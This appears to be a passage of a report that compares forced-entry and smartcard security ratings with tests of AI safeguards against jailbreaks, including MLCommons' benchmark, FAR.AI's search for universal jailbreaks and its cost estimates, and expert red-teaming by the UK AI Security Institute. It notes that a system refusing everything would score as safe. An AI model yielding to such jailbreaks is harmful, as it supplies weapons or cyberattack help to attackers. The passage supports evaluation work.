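Leaving rests out of the ten minutes makes the rating cautious in one respect, since real intruders also have to catch their breath and change discs. The 30-minute limit makes it less cautious. If pauses leave the attacker only eight minutes of work in half an hour, the attack counts as a failure, even though two more minutes of work might have finished the job. The limit seems reasonable for a burglar who fears discovery, but less so for one who has a whole weekend in an empty warehouse.

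The site owner compares the delay with the time help takes to arrive. The Singapore Police Force's *Guidelines on Forced Entry Protection* treats certified products as a means of holding attackers until a response unit reaches them. If an alarm sounds at the first blow and guards arrive in eight minutes, a D10 door should be enough against one attacker with kit D. But if the alarm sounds only when the door opens, the delay is over before the guards set out.

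BRE's *Assuring protection against forced entry* describes a separate BRE standard, LPS 1673, for attackers who want to hurt people and do not care about noise. The standard rates resistance to a single violent intruder in steps from 30 to 300 seconds. The shorter times suit attacks in which the people inside need only enough time to lock themselves in or escape.

### Fixing the attacker's budget

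A crash rating such as V/7200[N2A]/64/90 describes the attack itself, including the angle at which the truck hits the barrier. A letter in LPS 1175 describes only the attackers' resources. The standard sets the tools, people and time available to the attackers but lets them choose their method. Results of this type are effort ratings, because they state how much effort an attacker needed or was allowed.

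A little notation makes the difference clearer. Let K be the tools and people that a rating allows, and let M(K) be the set of all the methods they could use. If t(m) is the working time that method m needs to get through a given product, the true delay is

T(K) = the smallest t(m) for any method m in M(K)

The rating is meant to be a safe lower estimate of T(K). A D10 door should resist anything one person can do with kit D for ten minutes, including methods nobody had written down when BRE Global published the standard.

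This definition also puts the ratings in order. Each kit allows at least as much as the one before it, so a larger kit can only add methods to M(K), which cannot raise the minimum. A door that truly resists kit D for ten minutes must therefore resist kit C for ten minutes too. Crash tests lack this guarantee, since some arm barriers stop a truck but not a small car. For such barriers, CPNI recommends additional tests: a crash test with a car and, where necessary, VADS, possibly with a 4x4 as well.

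LPS 1175 lets testers choose their method, but it excludes explosives, chemicals, gunfire and vehicle impact, and covers electrical manipulation only as far as the listed tools allow. It also excludes climbing over a fence or tunnelling under it. A fence can therefore earn a high rating for resisting a petrol saw even though an intruder with a ladder could get over it in seconds. BRE Global reduces this risk by setting minimum heights, such as 2.8 m for a fence with a ten-minute rating. Giving testers a budget of tools and time protects against unexpected attacks only when those attacks use methods within the test's scope.

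The test tool kits also go out of date as cordless tools become more powerful and cheaper. An intruder who would once have carried a hacksaw may now carry a grinder. BRE Global revises the kits from time to time. When it introduced the letter-and-number ratings, it also added an electrical wire, a cargo strap and two kinds of key to kit A. Each rating therefore refers to a particular issue of the standard, and a buyer should check which one.

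The same idea could suit jailbreaks, since no tester can list them all in advance. Its main weakness would remain, which is that someone still has to find the fastest method.

### How far the result depends on the testers

No team can try every method in M(K). It tries a smaller set, S, and records the shortest time among those attempts:

T̂ = the smallest t(m) for any method m in S

Because S is only part of M(K), T̂ can equal or exceed the true delay but can't fall below it, apart from measurement error and differences between specimens. A mediocre team therefore makes a product look better than it is. If the hinge side of the steel door gives way in 8 minutes and 45 seconds but the team attacks only the lock, the door still gets its D10 rating. Errors in a crash test are less one-sided, since a truck that is slightly too light makes the barrier look stronger and one that is slightly too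 heavy makes it look weaker.

Several of BRE Global's rules bring S closer to the methods that matter. The team can use the drawings to decide where to look, and exploratory attacks let it discard poor ideas before the tests that count. The team has probably broken into many similar products and knows more about this one than most burglars will. These advantages partly compensate for the limited number of attempts.

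BRE says that more than 95% of security products fall short of their makers' performance expectations when first submitted for testing. BRE sells testing, so it benefits from a high figure, and it gives no breakdown by product or standard. Even if the true share is much lower, it suggests that testers who can freely choose their method find weaknesses that designers miss. Designers know their own product well, but they may have thought mainly about the attacks they designed it to resist.

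"In the opinion of the test team" still leaves a good deal to judgement. Two competent laboratories might attack the same door in different places, though they could run almost the same truck crash from the same standard. BRE Global limits this variation by allowing other organisations to test or certify products to its standard only after it has trained, assessed and licensed them. But this also means that one company writes the rules, tests products against them and issues the certificates, while different organisations do these three jobs for crash-tested barriers.

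A field with many competing laboratories needs another way to keep their judgements consistent. Smartcard certification has had this problem for more than two decades.

### Attack potential: a points score for smartcards

Smartcards, such as bank cards and electronic identity cards, contain a small computer chip that has to keep its secret keys safe even when the attacker owns the card and can take it apart. Laboratories evaluate these chips under the Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying the security of IT products. They try to extract the secrets, then work out how much effort the attack would take someone else, expressed as a points score called the attack potential.

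Merle, in *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, traces the scoring table to an informal group of chip makers, card vendors, laboratories and certification bodies that wanted different evaluations to produce comparable results. The current European rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. At publication, the European Commission had not yet adopted this version as binding.

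The evaluator gives points for each of these factors:

- **Time**, from less than an hour to more than four months.
- **Expertise**, from a layman to a group of experts in different fields. A "proficient" attacker can follow an existing procedure, while an "expert" can invent or adapt one.
- **Knowledge of the product**, from public information to design secrets that only a few people at the developer know.
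- **Access**, measured mainly by how many sample chips the attacker needs.
- **Equipment**, which counts as standard up to about €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that.

An attack's score also includes extra points if the laboratory used special samples, for example ones with known keys or with some protections switched off. These samples speed up the work, but a real attacker may not be able to get them. The evaluator therefore estimates the score twice, once for the attack with the samples and once for an attack without them, and normally uses the lower score.

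ENISA also divides every attack into two phases. Identification is the effort of devising the attack and showing that it works, and exploitation is the effort of repeating it on another card with the first attacker's written instructions. The evaluator scores both phases and adds the scores. ENISA assumes the worst case, in which the first attacker shares everything, although it concedes that rival criminals might not. If the first phase reveals a master key that works on every card, the evaluator scores exploitation as zero because the instructions already contain the key.

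In one of ENISA's examples, an attacker uses a laser to disturb a vulnerable chip while it is working, so that it skips a security check. The chip's package is simple and easy to remove.

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month | 3 | Under a week | 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 2 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
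| Access | Fewer than 10 samples | 0 | Fewer than 10 samples | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Special samples | Not required | 0 | Not applicable | – |
| **Subtotal** | | **8** | | **10** |

The total is 8 + 10 = 18. A chip that scores 15 or below gets no rating. A score of 16 to 20 means that the chip resists attackers with "Basic" potential, 21 to 24 is "Enhanced-Basic", 25 to 30 is "Moderate", and 31 or more is "High". This chip resists only the weakest class of attacker, because any attacker whose potential exceeds 18 points can carry out the laser attack.

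ENISA then puts the same vulnerable chip in a tougher package, glued to a second chip that it needs to work. The attacker will probably destroy many samples while learning to separate the two chips, which adds 2 points to identification and 4 to exploitation. The total rises to 24, or Enhanced-Basic, although the flaw in the chip is unchanged. The score measures the effort and resources needed for the whole attack, so the developer gets credit for anything that increases them.

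The figures look more exact than they are. A month of work and a laser bench each add 3 points to identification, but nothing in the arithmetic justifies weighting them equally. Small judgements can also change a chip's rating. With a package of medium difficulty, ENISA's chip scores 21, just inside Enhanced-Basic. If the evaluator had given the package no points for identification, the chip would have scored 20 and been rated Basic. ENISA requires the evaluator to justify each value and allows the developer to challenge it. If they cannot agree, the certification body decides.

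Under LPS 1175, the attacker's resources are fixed first, and testers check whether any attack succeeds within them. Attack potential scoring starts from a successful attack and estimates the resources it required. This second approach suits smartcards because a laboratory cannot work on an attack for as long as a determined criminal could. ENISA expects an evaluator to take about three person-months to test a new chip from scratch. If an attack has partly worked, the evaluator can estimate how long the rest would take instead of completing it. The evaluator must support any estimate of more than four months with measurements, not just intuition or a lucky result.

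### Keeping the attacks up to date

Laboratories still need a common starting point, so ENISA's document includes a catalogue of attack methods. These include physically tampering with the chip, disturbing it with light or voltage, reading secrets from its power consumption, and attacking its software. Evaluators must consider every method but need not carry out each one on every product. The catalogue is a minimum rather than a fixed set of tests, because ENISA says it is not exhaustive and encourages laboratories to look for new attacks.

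Schröder, presenting worked examples for the expert group that maintains the method, warned evaluators that they must follow up with penetration tests when they cannot tell from studying the design on paper whether an attack works.

That group, the JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup (JHAS), brings together certification bodies, laboratories, developers and users. Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* describes it as industry-led and names a director from the chip maker ST Microelectronics. The companies whose products face the attacks therefore help decide which attacks laboratories must consider. They also know the chips and the equipment market better than most outsiders, and the certification bodies in the group have reason to resist a list that is too lenient. According to CARDIS's *Workshop on Physical Attacks*, JHAS and its predecessors spent years adding detail to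 the method and to the attacks on the list, and both must be revised continually as attacks improve.

The scores change along with the list. A laboratory that invents a new attack can count the time and expertise that went into developing it. Once others know the attack well, those points no longer reflect the effort a newcomer would need. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), on which ENISA based its text, has certification bodies agree when an attack is "mature", after which it earns no points for development. ENISA also expects to revise its table of equipment as tools become cheaper. An unchanged chip can therefore score lower in a later evaluation.

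Certification bodies can also test the laboratories that evaluate products. IPA's *JISEC-Evaluation and Certification[Hardware]* reports that Japan's certification body has helped to develop sample smartcards for checking how well laboratories carry out attacks. An examiner who knows a card's flaws can see which ones a laboratory missed, which an ordinary evaluation cannot reveal.

Even this system can miss a serious flaw for years. In 2024 the security firm NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, a weakness in cryptographic software from the chip maker Infineon. An attacker with physical access to an affected device, such as a YubiKey 5 login key, could extract a secret key and clone the device. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks* puts the cost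 of the equipment at about €11,000. Even a single instrument at that price would barely count as specialised rather than standard equipment under ENISA's threshold. The expertise to find the flaw was scarcer than the equipment, and NinjaLab began by studying a more open card built on a similar chip.

If the 80 evaluations had been independent and each had only a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the probability that all of them would miss it would have been 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. They were probably far from independent, because laboratories share a catalogue and tend to look in the same places. Under ENISA's rules, a laboratory that evaluates a product built on a certified chip also relies on the chip's earlier evaluation instead of repeating it, so some of the 80 teams may never have examined the faulty code. After the disclosure, some products certified by Germany's Federal Office for Information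 Security needed new certificates because they met the criteria only with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

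## AI safeguards tested with fixed sets of attacks

ENISA encourages smartcard laboratories to look for attacks beyond its catalogue. Two AI test schemes published in 2026 instead fix the attacks in advance, much as a crash standard fixes the classes of truck, so that every system faces the same test. MLCommons measures how much worse a system behaves under attack. FAR.AI counts the universal jailbreaks in a fixed pool of attacks and estimates the cost of finding one.

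### One request, asked plainly and under attack

The MLCommons test compares a system's answers to the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, first sent each system a plain request, called a seed prompt. They then sent versions of it rewritten with known jailbreaks, and the same automated graders judged all the answers. The result is the Resilience Gap:

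RG = S(plain) − S(attack)

Here S(plain) and S(attack) are the percentages of safe answers to the plain requests and under attack. Across all systems, safe answers fell from 88.92% to 81.35% under attack, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. Crash tests have no equivalent of the plain request, since a bollard can't fail if nothing hits it, while an AI model sometimes gives a harmful answer to someone who simply asks for it.

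The test covered eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Maple and colleagues chose them mainly by recent downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with at most one per developer in each of two size classes. Using open-weight models let MLCommons control who kept copies of its prompts and avoided terms of service that forbid attacks on some companies' hosted models. But the results provide little information about the filters and account monitoring that surround a commercial chatbot.

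The 264 seed prompts cover eleven hazards, including violent crime, privacy and indiscriminate weapons, with 24 prompts for each. The team ran a public set of about 12,000 prompts through twelve systems, kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two, and ranked them by how many systems had answered safely. Two people then picked 24 from the top 75 for each hazard. This procedure favours requests that most systems refuse but that can still draw a harmful answer, which leaves room for a jailbreak to increase the number of unsafe answers. Because the prompts were selected this way, the 11.08% figure does not estimate how often these models give unsafe answers in ordinary use.

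MLCommons has not disclosed which jailbreaks it used, although authorised auditors and researchers can examine them. If developers knew the list, they could train a model on it, and the model may then resist few other jailbreaks. Secrecy reduces this risk, but it also prevents other laboratories from repeating the test without MLCommons' help. Barrier standards don't need this secrecy, because a bollard designed specifically to pass the test with a 7,200 kg truck will stop trucks of that weight.

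### What the averages conceal

The attacks made the most difference for some of the requests that models had refused most reliably. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons. The baseline rates rest on small numbers, since 1.56% is only three unsafe answers out of 192 (24 prompts on each of eight systems). But increases of 14 or 15 points are too large to be explained by a few unlucky answers, so a model's refusal of a plain request is a poor guide to how it will respond under attack.

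The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. Since the average for all eight was 7.57, the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. Maple and colleagues treat the difference between the size classes as preliminary because they tested so few models. They also warn against treating the drop from 19.8 points in version 0.5 of the benchmark as progress, because the models, prompts, attacks and graders all changed. Buyers of barriers face a similar problem when they compare PAS 68 and IWA 14-1 ratings.

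Each system also gets a grade. A system is "Excellent" if no more than 0.1% of its answers are unsafe, but the other grades depend on how it compares with a reference model. A "Very Good" system, for example, gives unsafe answers at most half as often as the reference model. If MLCommons chose a reference model that gave more unsafe answers, the same system could get a better grade. In a crash test, by contrast, a bollard's penetration distance of 1.3 m does not depend on how other bollards performed.

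A more serious problem for a buyer is that the Resilience Gap averages over attacks, while a real attacker can choose whichever kind works best. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for encoding tricks and several other categories. LPS 1175 deals with this problem by failing a door if any one attack gets through within the time limit, however many others the door resisted.

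### Why some systems did better under attack

Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. By contrast, MLCommons had reported that none of the 39 models in its earlier round scored as well under attack as without it.

Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations. A model may fail to understand a heavily disguised request and reply with something harmless. It may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse, whatever the request inside. Or it may give a harmful answer that is itself disguised, which the graders fail to decode. Only the second reflects a working safeguard, and even then the model might refuse a harmless request written in the same style.

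Chance could also explain a small negative gap. Each system received only 264 plain requests, so if about 11% of its answers were unsafe, sampling error would be roughly 4 points in either direction.

A negative gap should give little reassurance, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), attacks that required little skill succeeded against it 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. One was a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor, which worked unchanged. The two tests used different requests and graders, but the choice of attacks probably accounts for much of the difference in results. A model can resist most attacks on a fixed list and still have no defence against a publicly available one.

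A system that refused every request would score even better, because it would give no unsafe answers with or without an attack. Its gap would be zero and its grade "Excellent". Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe" and recommend reading safety scores alongside measures of capability.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests models on both harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. Its index combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, and gives refusals more weight because the harms it covers are severe. A certificate for safeguards would similarly need to check that harmless requests are still answered.

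### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI's test is closer to LPS 1175, because it looks for individual attacks that work reliably. The team assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). These can combine into more than 100 million attacks, called variants, of which the team tested 1,500. Software drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500 by judging which combinations tend to work. Neither set was tailored to a particular model, and both stayed the same throughout the test.

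The variants had to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests in each domain openly state a harmful aim. The other half are technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use. Two outside experts reviewed each technical question, and they sometimes disagreed about those on chemistry and explosives, where harmful and legitimate knowledge overlap more.

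The team also sent the models each request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests at least once, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. The jailbreaks therefore caused almost all the harmful answers in the main test.

Running every variant on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the team screened the variants in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

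1. Each variant tried 8 requests in each domain and went forward if it succeeded on at least 4.
2. The survivors tried 24 new requests and needed at least 12 successes.
3. Those that remained tried all 72 requests in the domain. A variant that succeeded on at least 54, or 75%, counted as a universal jailbreak.

The first stage took 60,000 attempts per model. Such screening can discard an effective attack by chance, but the risk is small. If the graders made no mistakes, a variant that truly worked on 75% of requests would fail the first stage about 3% of the time.

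| Model | Universal among 1,000 random variants | Hit rate | Universal among 500 expert-chosen variants | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 6.3% | 385 | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.8% | 231 | 46.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The table counts a variant once if it was universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI describes the expert's advantage as roughly tenfold, but the expert had half as many variants. Per variant, the expert's success rate was about 12 times as high against Grok 4.5 and 26 times as high against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

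The difference between those two models is too large to be due to luck in the random draw. For random variants, the 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 8% for Grok and about 1% to 3% for Gemini.

The expert's results are harder to reproduce than those of the random search, because another red-teamer would choose different variants. To some extent, they also only confirmed what random search had already found, which makes them matter less to a certificate. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains, the success rates from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Random search may therefore be enough to rank weak systems, but it greatly understates how easily a skilled person could break them.

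Another ranking gives the results some support. In August, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its security index.

### Results for one version and one domain

A newer model from the same developer is not necessarily safer. The expert's variants included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had at least about as many, and random search found more overall. On this evidence, a buyer worried about biological weapons would prefer Grok 4.5, but one worried about cyberattacks would have no reason to. Buyers could not see this difference from a certificate that covered "Grok" in general.

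FAR.AI's publicity piece *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. This is hard to reconcile with the technical report, in which neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on that model. The $58 is an average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain.

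The version name does not fully identify what FAR.AI tested. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after dealing with the cyber jailbreak that led to the model's suspension. FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July, so the zero applies to the repaired version. In the first stage, the setting for how long a model reasons before answering was medium for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and high for the other two models. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, in which case the two strongest models passed at a slight disadvantage.

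### What a jailbreak costs to find

FAR.AI expresses its results in dollars in two ways. The simpler method divides the amount spent testing a model by the number of universal jailbreaks that random search found. This gives about $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so the second method estimates the cost of finding the first. It assumes that the attacker takes variants in random order, tries each on 8 requests, and discards any that succeed on fewer than half. Each survivor then faces a longer test of 103 requests in all, enough for reasonable statistical confidence that it clears the 75% threshold. The expected cost is approximately

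price per request × requests per variant × variants tried before one succeeds

Suppose each request costs 3 cents, one variant in ten survives the first check, and one in fifty is universal. The attacker sends 8 requests for every variant and another 95 for each survivor, an average of 17.5 per variant. The expected cost is $0.03 × 17.5 × 50, or about $26. An attacker who skipped the first check would send all 103 requests for every variant and spend about $155. The full calculation also gives a higher cost if the successful variants are near-copies, since ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer separate chances than ten different ideas.

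The cost depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. For cyberattack with Grok 4.5, it is $24 by simple division, $206 for an attacker who screens variants first, and $954 for one who doesn't. Timm and colleagues found that varying the assumptions behind the second method changed the amounts but not the order of the models, so the ranking deserves more trust than any particular price.

If no variant succeeds, the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI instead assumes about three expected successes in the pool, roughly the most that is compatible with finding none at 95% confidence. This gives a lower bound of $14,200. If a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker using this method would probably have to spend at least that much to find it.

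The bound is the same for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five domains, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. It depends more on how much FAR.AI searched than on how strong each safeguard is, so it cannot show which of the two leading models is harder to break. FAR.AI's headline comparison also mixes two methods, because this bound comes from the second and the $58 comes from the first. If both figures come from the second method, the bound is still about 70 to 140 times Grok's cost in the four domains where Grok failed.

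These prices leave out much of what ENISA counts when it scores an attack on a smartcard. They cover the fees for sending requests to the model, but not the skill needed to build FAR.AI's software or the time spent preparing the attacks. They also leave out the cost of opening new accounts after a ban. On the other hand, an expert could succeed with far fewer attempts than random search. The estimate also scales with the price of a request, so if a developer halved its prices, its estimated security would halve even if its safeguards stayed the same.

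### Grading an answer compared with measuring a distance

After a crash test, someone measures how far the truck went. PAS 68 and IWA 14-1 start the measurement at different points, but under either standard two competent people should get nearly the same number. An AI tester instead has to judge whether a model's response amounts to harmful help, and FAR.AI alone sent several hundred thousand prompts. Both FAR.AI and MLCommons leave most of these judgments to other AI models and check a sample by hand.

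They also define failure differently. For most hazards, MLCommons counts an answer as unsafe if it gives usable help or merely treats the harmful act as acceptable. FAR.AI counts an attack as a success only if the answer passes all three of its graders, which check whether it complies, whether it addresses the attacker's request, and whether it contains enough of the harmful details expected in such an answer.

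| | MLCommons | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answers labelled by people | 859 | 600 |
| Harmful answers that the graders missed | 16.4% | 23.6% |
| Harmless answers that the graders flagged | 37.9% | 2.3% |

The MLCommons and FAR.AI graders err in opposite directions. MLCommons tuned its graders to let few harmful answers through, so they raise many false alarms and tend to make systems look worse. FAR.AI's stricter definition tends to make systems look better. Its graders agreed with people on 89.0% of the sample, but nearly all the disagreements were jailbreaks that the graders had missed.

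Missed jailbreaks matter especially when a test has a pass threshold. If the graders overlook 23.6% of successes, an attack has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology they missed a third, so even an attack that always worked would average 48 successes out of 72, fewer than the 54 needed to pass. Yet ten variants passed in biology on Grok 4.3, so the miss rate must differ between attacks. The most effective ones may produce fuller answers that are easier to recognise. Still, a zero in biology is weaker evidence than a zero in cyber, where the graders missed only 11.4%.

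Nobody knows how often the graders miss real jailbreaks in answers from the models that passed. FAR.AI's hand-checked sample included 200 answers from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models, and people found no real jailbreaks among them. That is a good result for those models, but the graders' miss rate can't be measured on answers that contain no jailbreaks.

The grader error rates that MLCommons measured on a hand-checked sample cannot hold for its whole test. If the graders had wrongly flagged 37.9% of all safe answers, even a perfectly safe system would have appeared unsafe 37.9% of the time, but the overall figure under attack was only 18.65%. Plain refusals, which are easy to grade, probably made up a larger share of the full test than of the sample. Without error rates that apply to the full test, there is no simple way to correct the published results. The graders may also have wrongly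 flagged safe answers more often when jailbreaks made them look odd, which would exaggerate the Resilience Gap, while harmful answers they failed to decode would shrink it.

Human judgement is an imperfect standard to check against. MLCommons reports agreement of 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect, among nine people who independently labelled the same 40 answers, but only one person labelled each of the other answers. Two FAR.AI labellers reached 0.80 on a similar scale. FAR.AI's labellers were experts in jailbreaks rather than in chemistry or biology, and they judged whether an answer was specific and usable, not whether it was correct. Some jailbreaks counted as successful may therefore have produced answers that were confident but wrong. This is probably a smaller problem than it used to be, because Timm and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that more capable models lose little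 of their ability when jailbroken.

Sending more requests would reduce sampling error but would not correct a grader that keeps making the same mistake. MLCommons dropped one of its twelve attacks from the results because its graders could not handle it. It is withholding each system's results by hazard until it can publish them with margins of error.

### What the fixed tests leave out

MLCommons tests only exchanges of one written request and one answer. It excludes longer conversations, images, systems that use tools, and attacks by anyone with access to a model's inner workings. The last exclusion is a large gap for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one has that access.

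Attack success rates can differ greatly between single requests and longer conversations. Cisco (2026) found a difference of 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and of 35 points in the opposite direction for Nova Lite. A single-request result therefore can't simply be adjusted upwards to account for attacks made over a conversation.

FAR.AI allows images and follow-up messages, but it writes the follow-ups in advance and sends them regardless of how the model replies. Like MLCommons, it excludes methods in which attackers study the system's responses and revise their attack. Timm and colleagues left these methods for a later version because each requires a separate search against the live model, which would be too expensive to repeat across the whole test. They acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended systems, where fixed attacks tend to fail.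 The omission therefore matters most for the two models that passed.

Neither test includes harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would do well on FAR.AI's too. Fable 5's outer filters blocked all 360 of the plain harmful requests before the model could answer. They should block those requests, but the test doesn't measure how many harmless ones they would also block.

A fixed test can still use recent attacks. Gray Swan, the security company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models, and uses the attacks they invent in its private benchmarks. In November 2026 it reported that attacks seeking help with biological weapons succeeded on 2.9% of attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. Both models are newer than anything FAR.AI tested in July. Competitions can thus supply a repeatable test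 with new attacks from people who adapt their methods, although the attacks are fixed once they are in the test.

A model passes FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0, if no known or easily found attack of the listed kinds reliably gets it to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls this a floor and says that a pass is "not a certificate of safety". FAR.AI puts more weight on a failure, because it shows that a model is open to attacks that competitors already block with publicly described defences. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of buying AI systems. On the July results, that condition would rule out Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but would not help a buyer choose between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

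## AI safeguards tested by attackers who adapt

FAR.AI's attacks stay the same whatever the model replies, but a determined person would read each refusal and try something different. Experts at the British government's AI Security Institute do this. They pose as attackers, look for a universal jailbreak, and record how long it takes to find one. The result is an effort rating, like a smartcard's attack potential score.

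### Hours of expert effort

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. Against the older model, the expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, which got 98% of the requests answered. Breaking the newer model took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack, which got 89% answered.

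The ratio is rough because it compares only one successful search per model and has no margin of error. The 10 minutes also exclude the time someone else spent discovering the public weakness, while the seven hours include the time spent inventing the attack. If nobody had published that weakness, breaking the older model might have taken much longer, even with the same safeguards. Once someone has written down the newer attack, the next person will need less than seven hours to use it.

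The institute attributes the improvement to extra layers of defence, such as better safety training and real-time monitoring, and to developers' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. But by December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems answered nearly as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

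Other comparisons by the institute show gaps almost as large between models of similar age, and even within a single model.

| Comparison | Weaker case | Stronger case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Two recent models from different developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | At least 10 times as long |
| One model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
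| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the institute's red-team lead gives two times to jailbreak a single model, about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Developers build some filters for one subject only, and a subject with few harmless uses is easier to block. A certificate that gave a single time for the whole model would therefore mislead anyone worried about a less protected subject. With an open-weight model, users can also switch off the outer filters, and the developer cannot repair copies already downloaded.

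### Tests of newer models

The institute's results from 2026 mostly concern cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks the model carries out over many steps. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports a six-hour break of the newest ChatGPT, probably the same test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so the six-hour result applies to an earlier version. The institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

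For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds in which the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to block them. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, with no apparent loss of ability. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

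A door maker who keeps strengthening whatever fails an LPS 1175 test will eventually run out of weak points to fix. The rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 showed no sign of reaching that stage.

Biology and cyber are different subjects, so comparing the seven-hour result with these later ones doesn't show that safeguards got weaker. OpenAI's figures suggest that cyber is harder to guard. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases.

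### What testers can see

Official testers get information that ordinary attackers lack. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the institute the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the filters' result for each attempt in real time. BRE Global's testers similarly study the drawings of a door before they attack it.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes even broader access. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the British institute's American counterpart. Over about a year, both bodies tested successive versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its models against jailbreaks. Anthropic gave them prototypes before release and models at every level of protection, from none to full. It also shared details of the safeguards' design, a record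 of known vulnerabilities, the criteria for judging answers, and the filters' scores in real time. Anthropic and the testers talked daily during critical periods.

The government testers found weaknesses before and after release, including several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of them one by one. In one case, it decided that blocking a single jailbreak would not be enough, so it restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness. The testers also built software that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became an effective universal one.

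This is good evidence that repeated testing by outsiders improves safeguards. It is much weaker evidence of how strong the safeguards became, because Anthropic's account does not report hours of testing, success rates or the number of failed attempts, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that the collaboration worked. The arrangement was also more like development testing than certification, since the product kept changing in response to the testers.

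Privileged access makes effort figures harder to interpret. ENISA asks smartcard laboratories to estimate the effort without that access as well, but OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.6 tests gives no such estimate. An equally skilled outsider would probably have needed longer than the institute's experts, but how much longer is unknown. There are also far more outsiders, and they have no deadline.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same model

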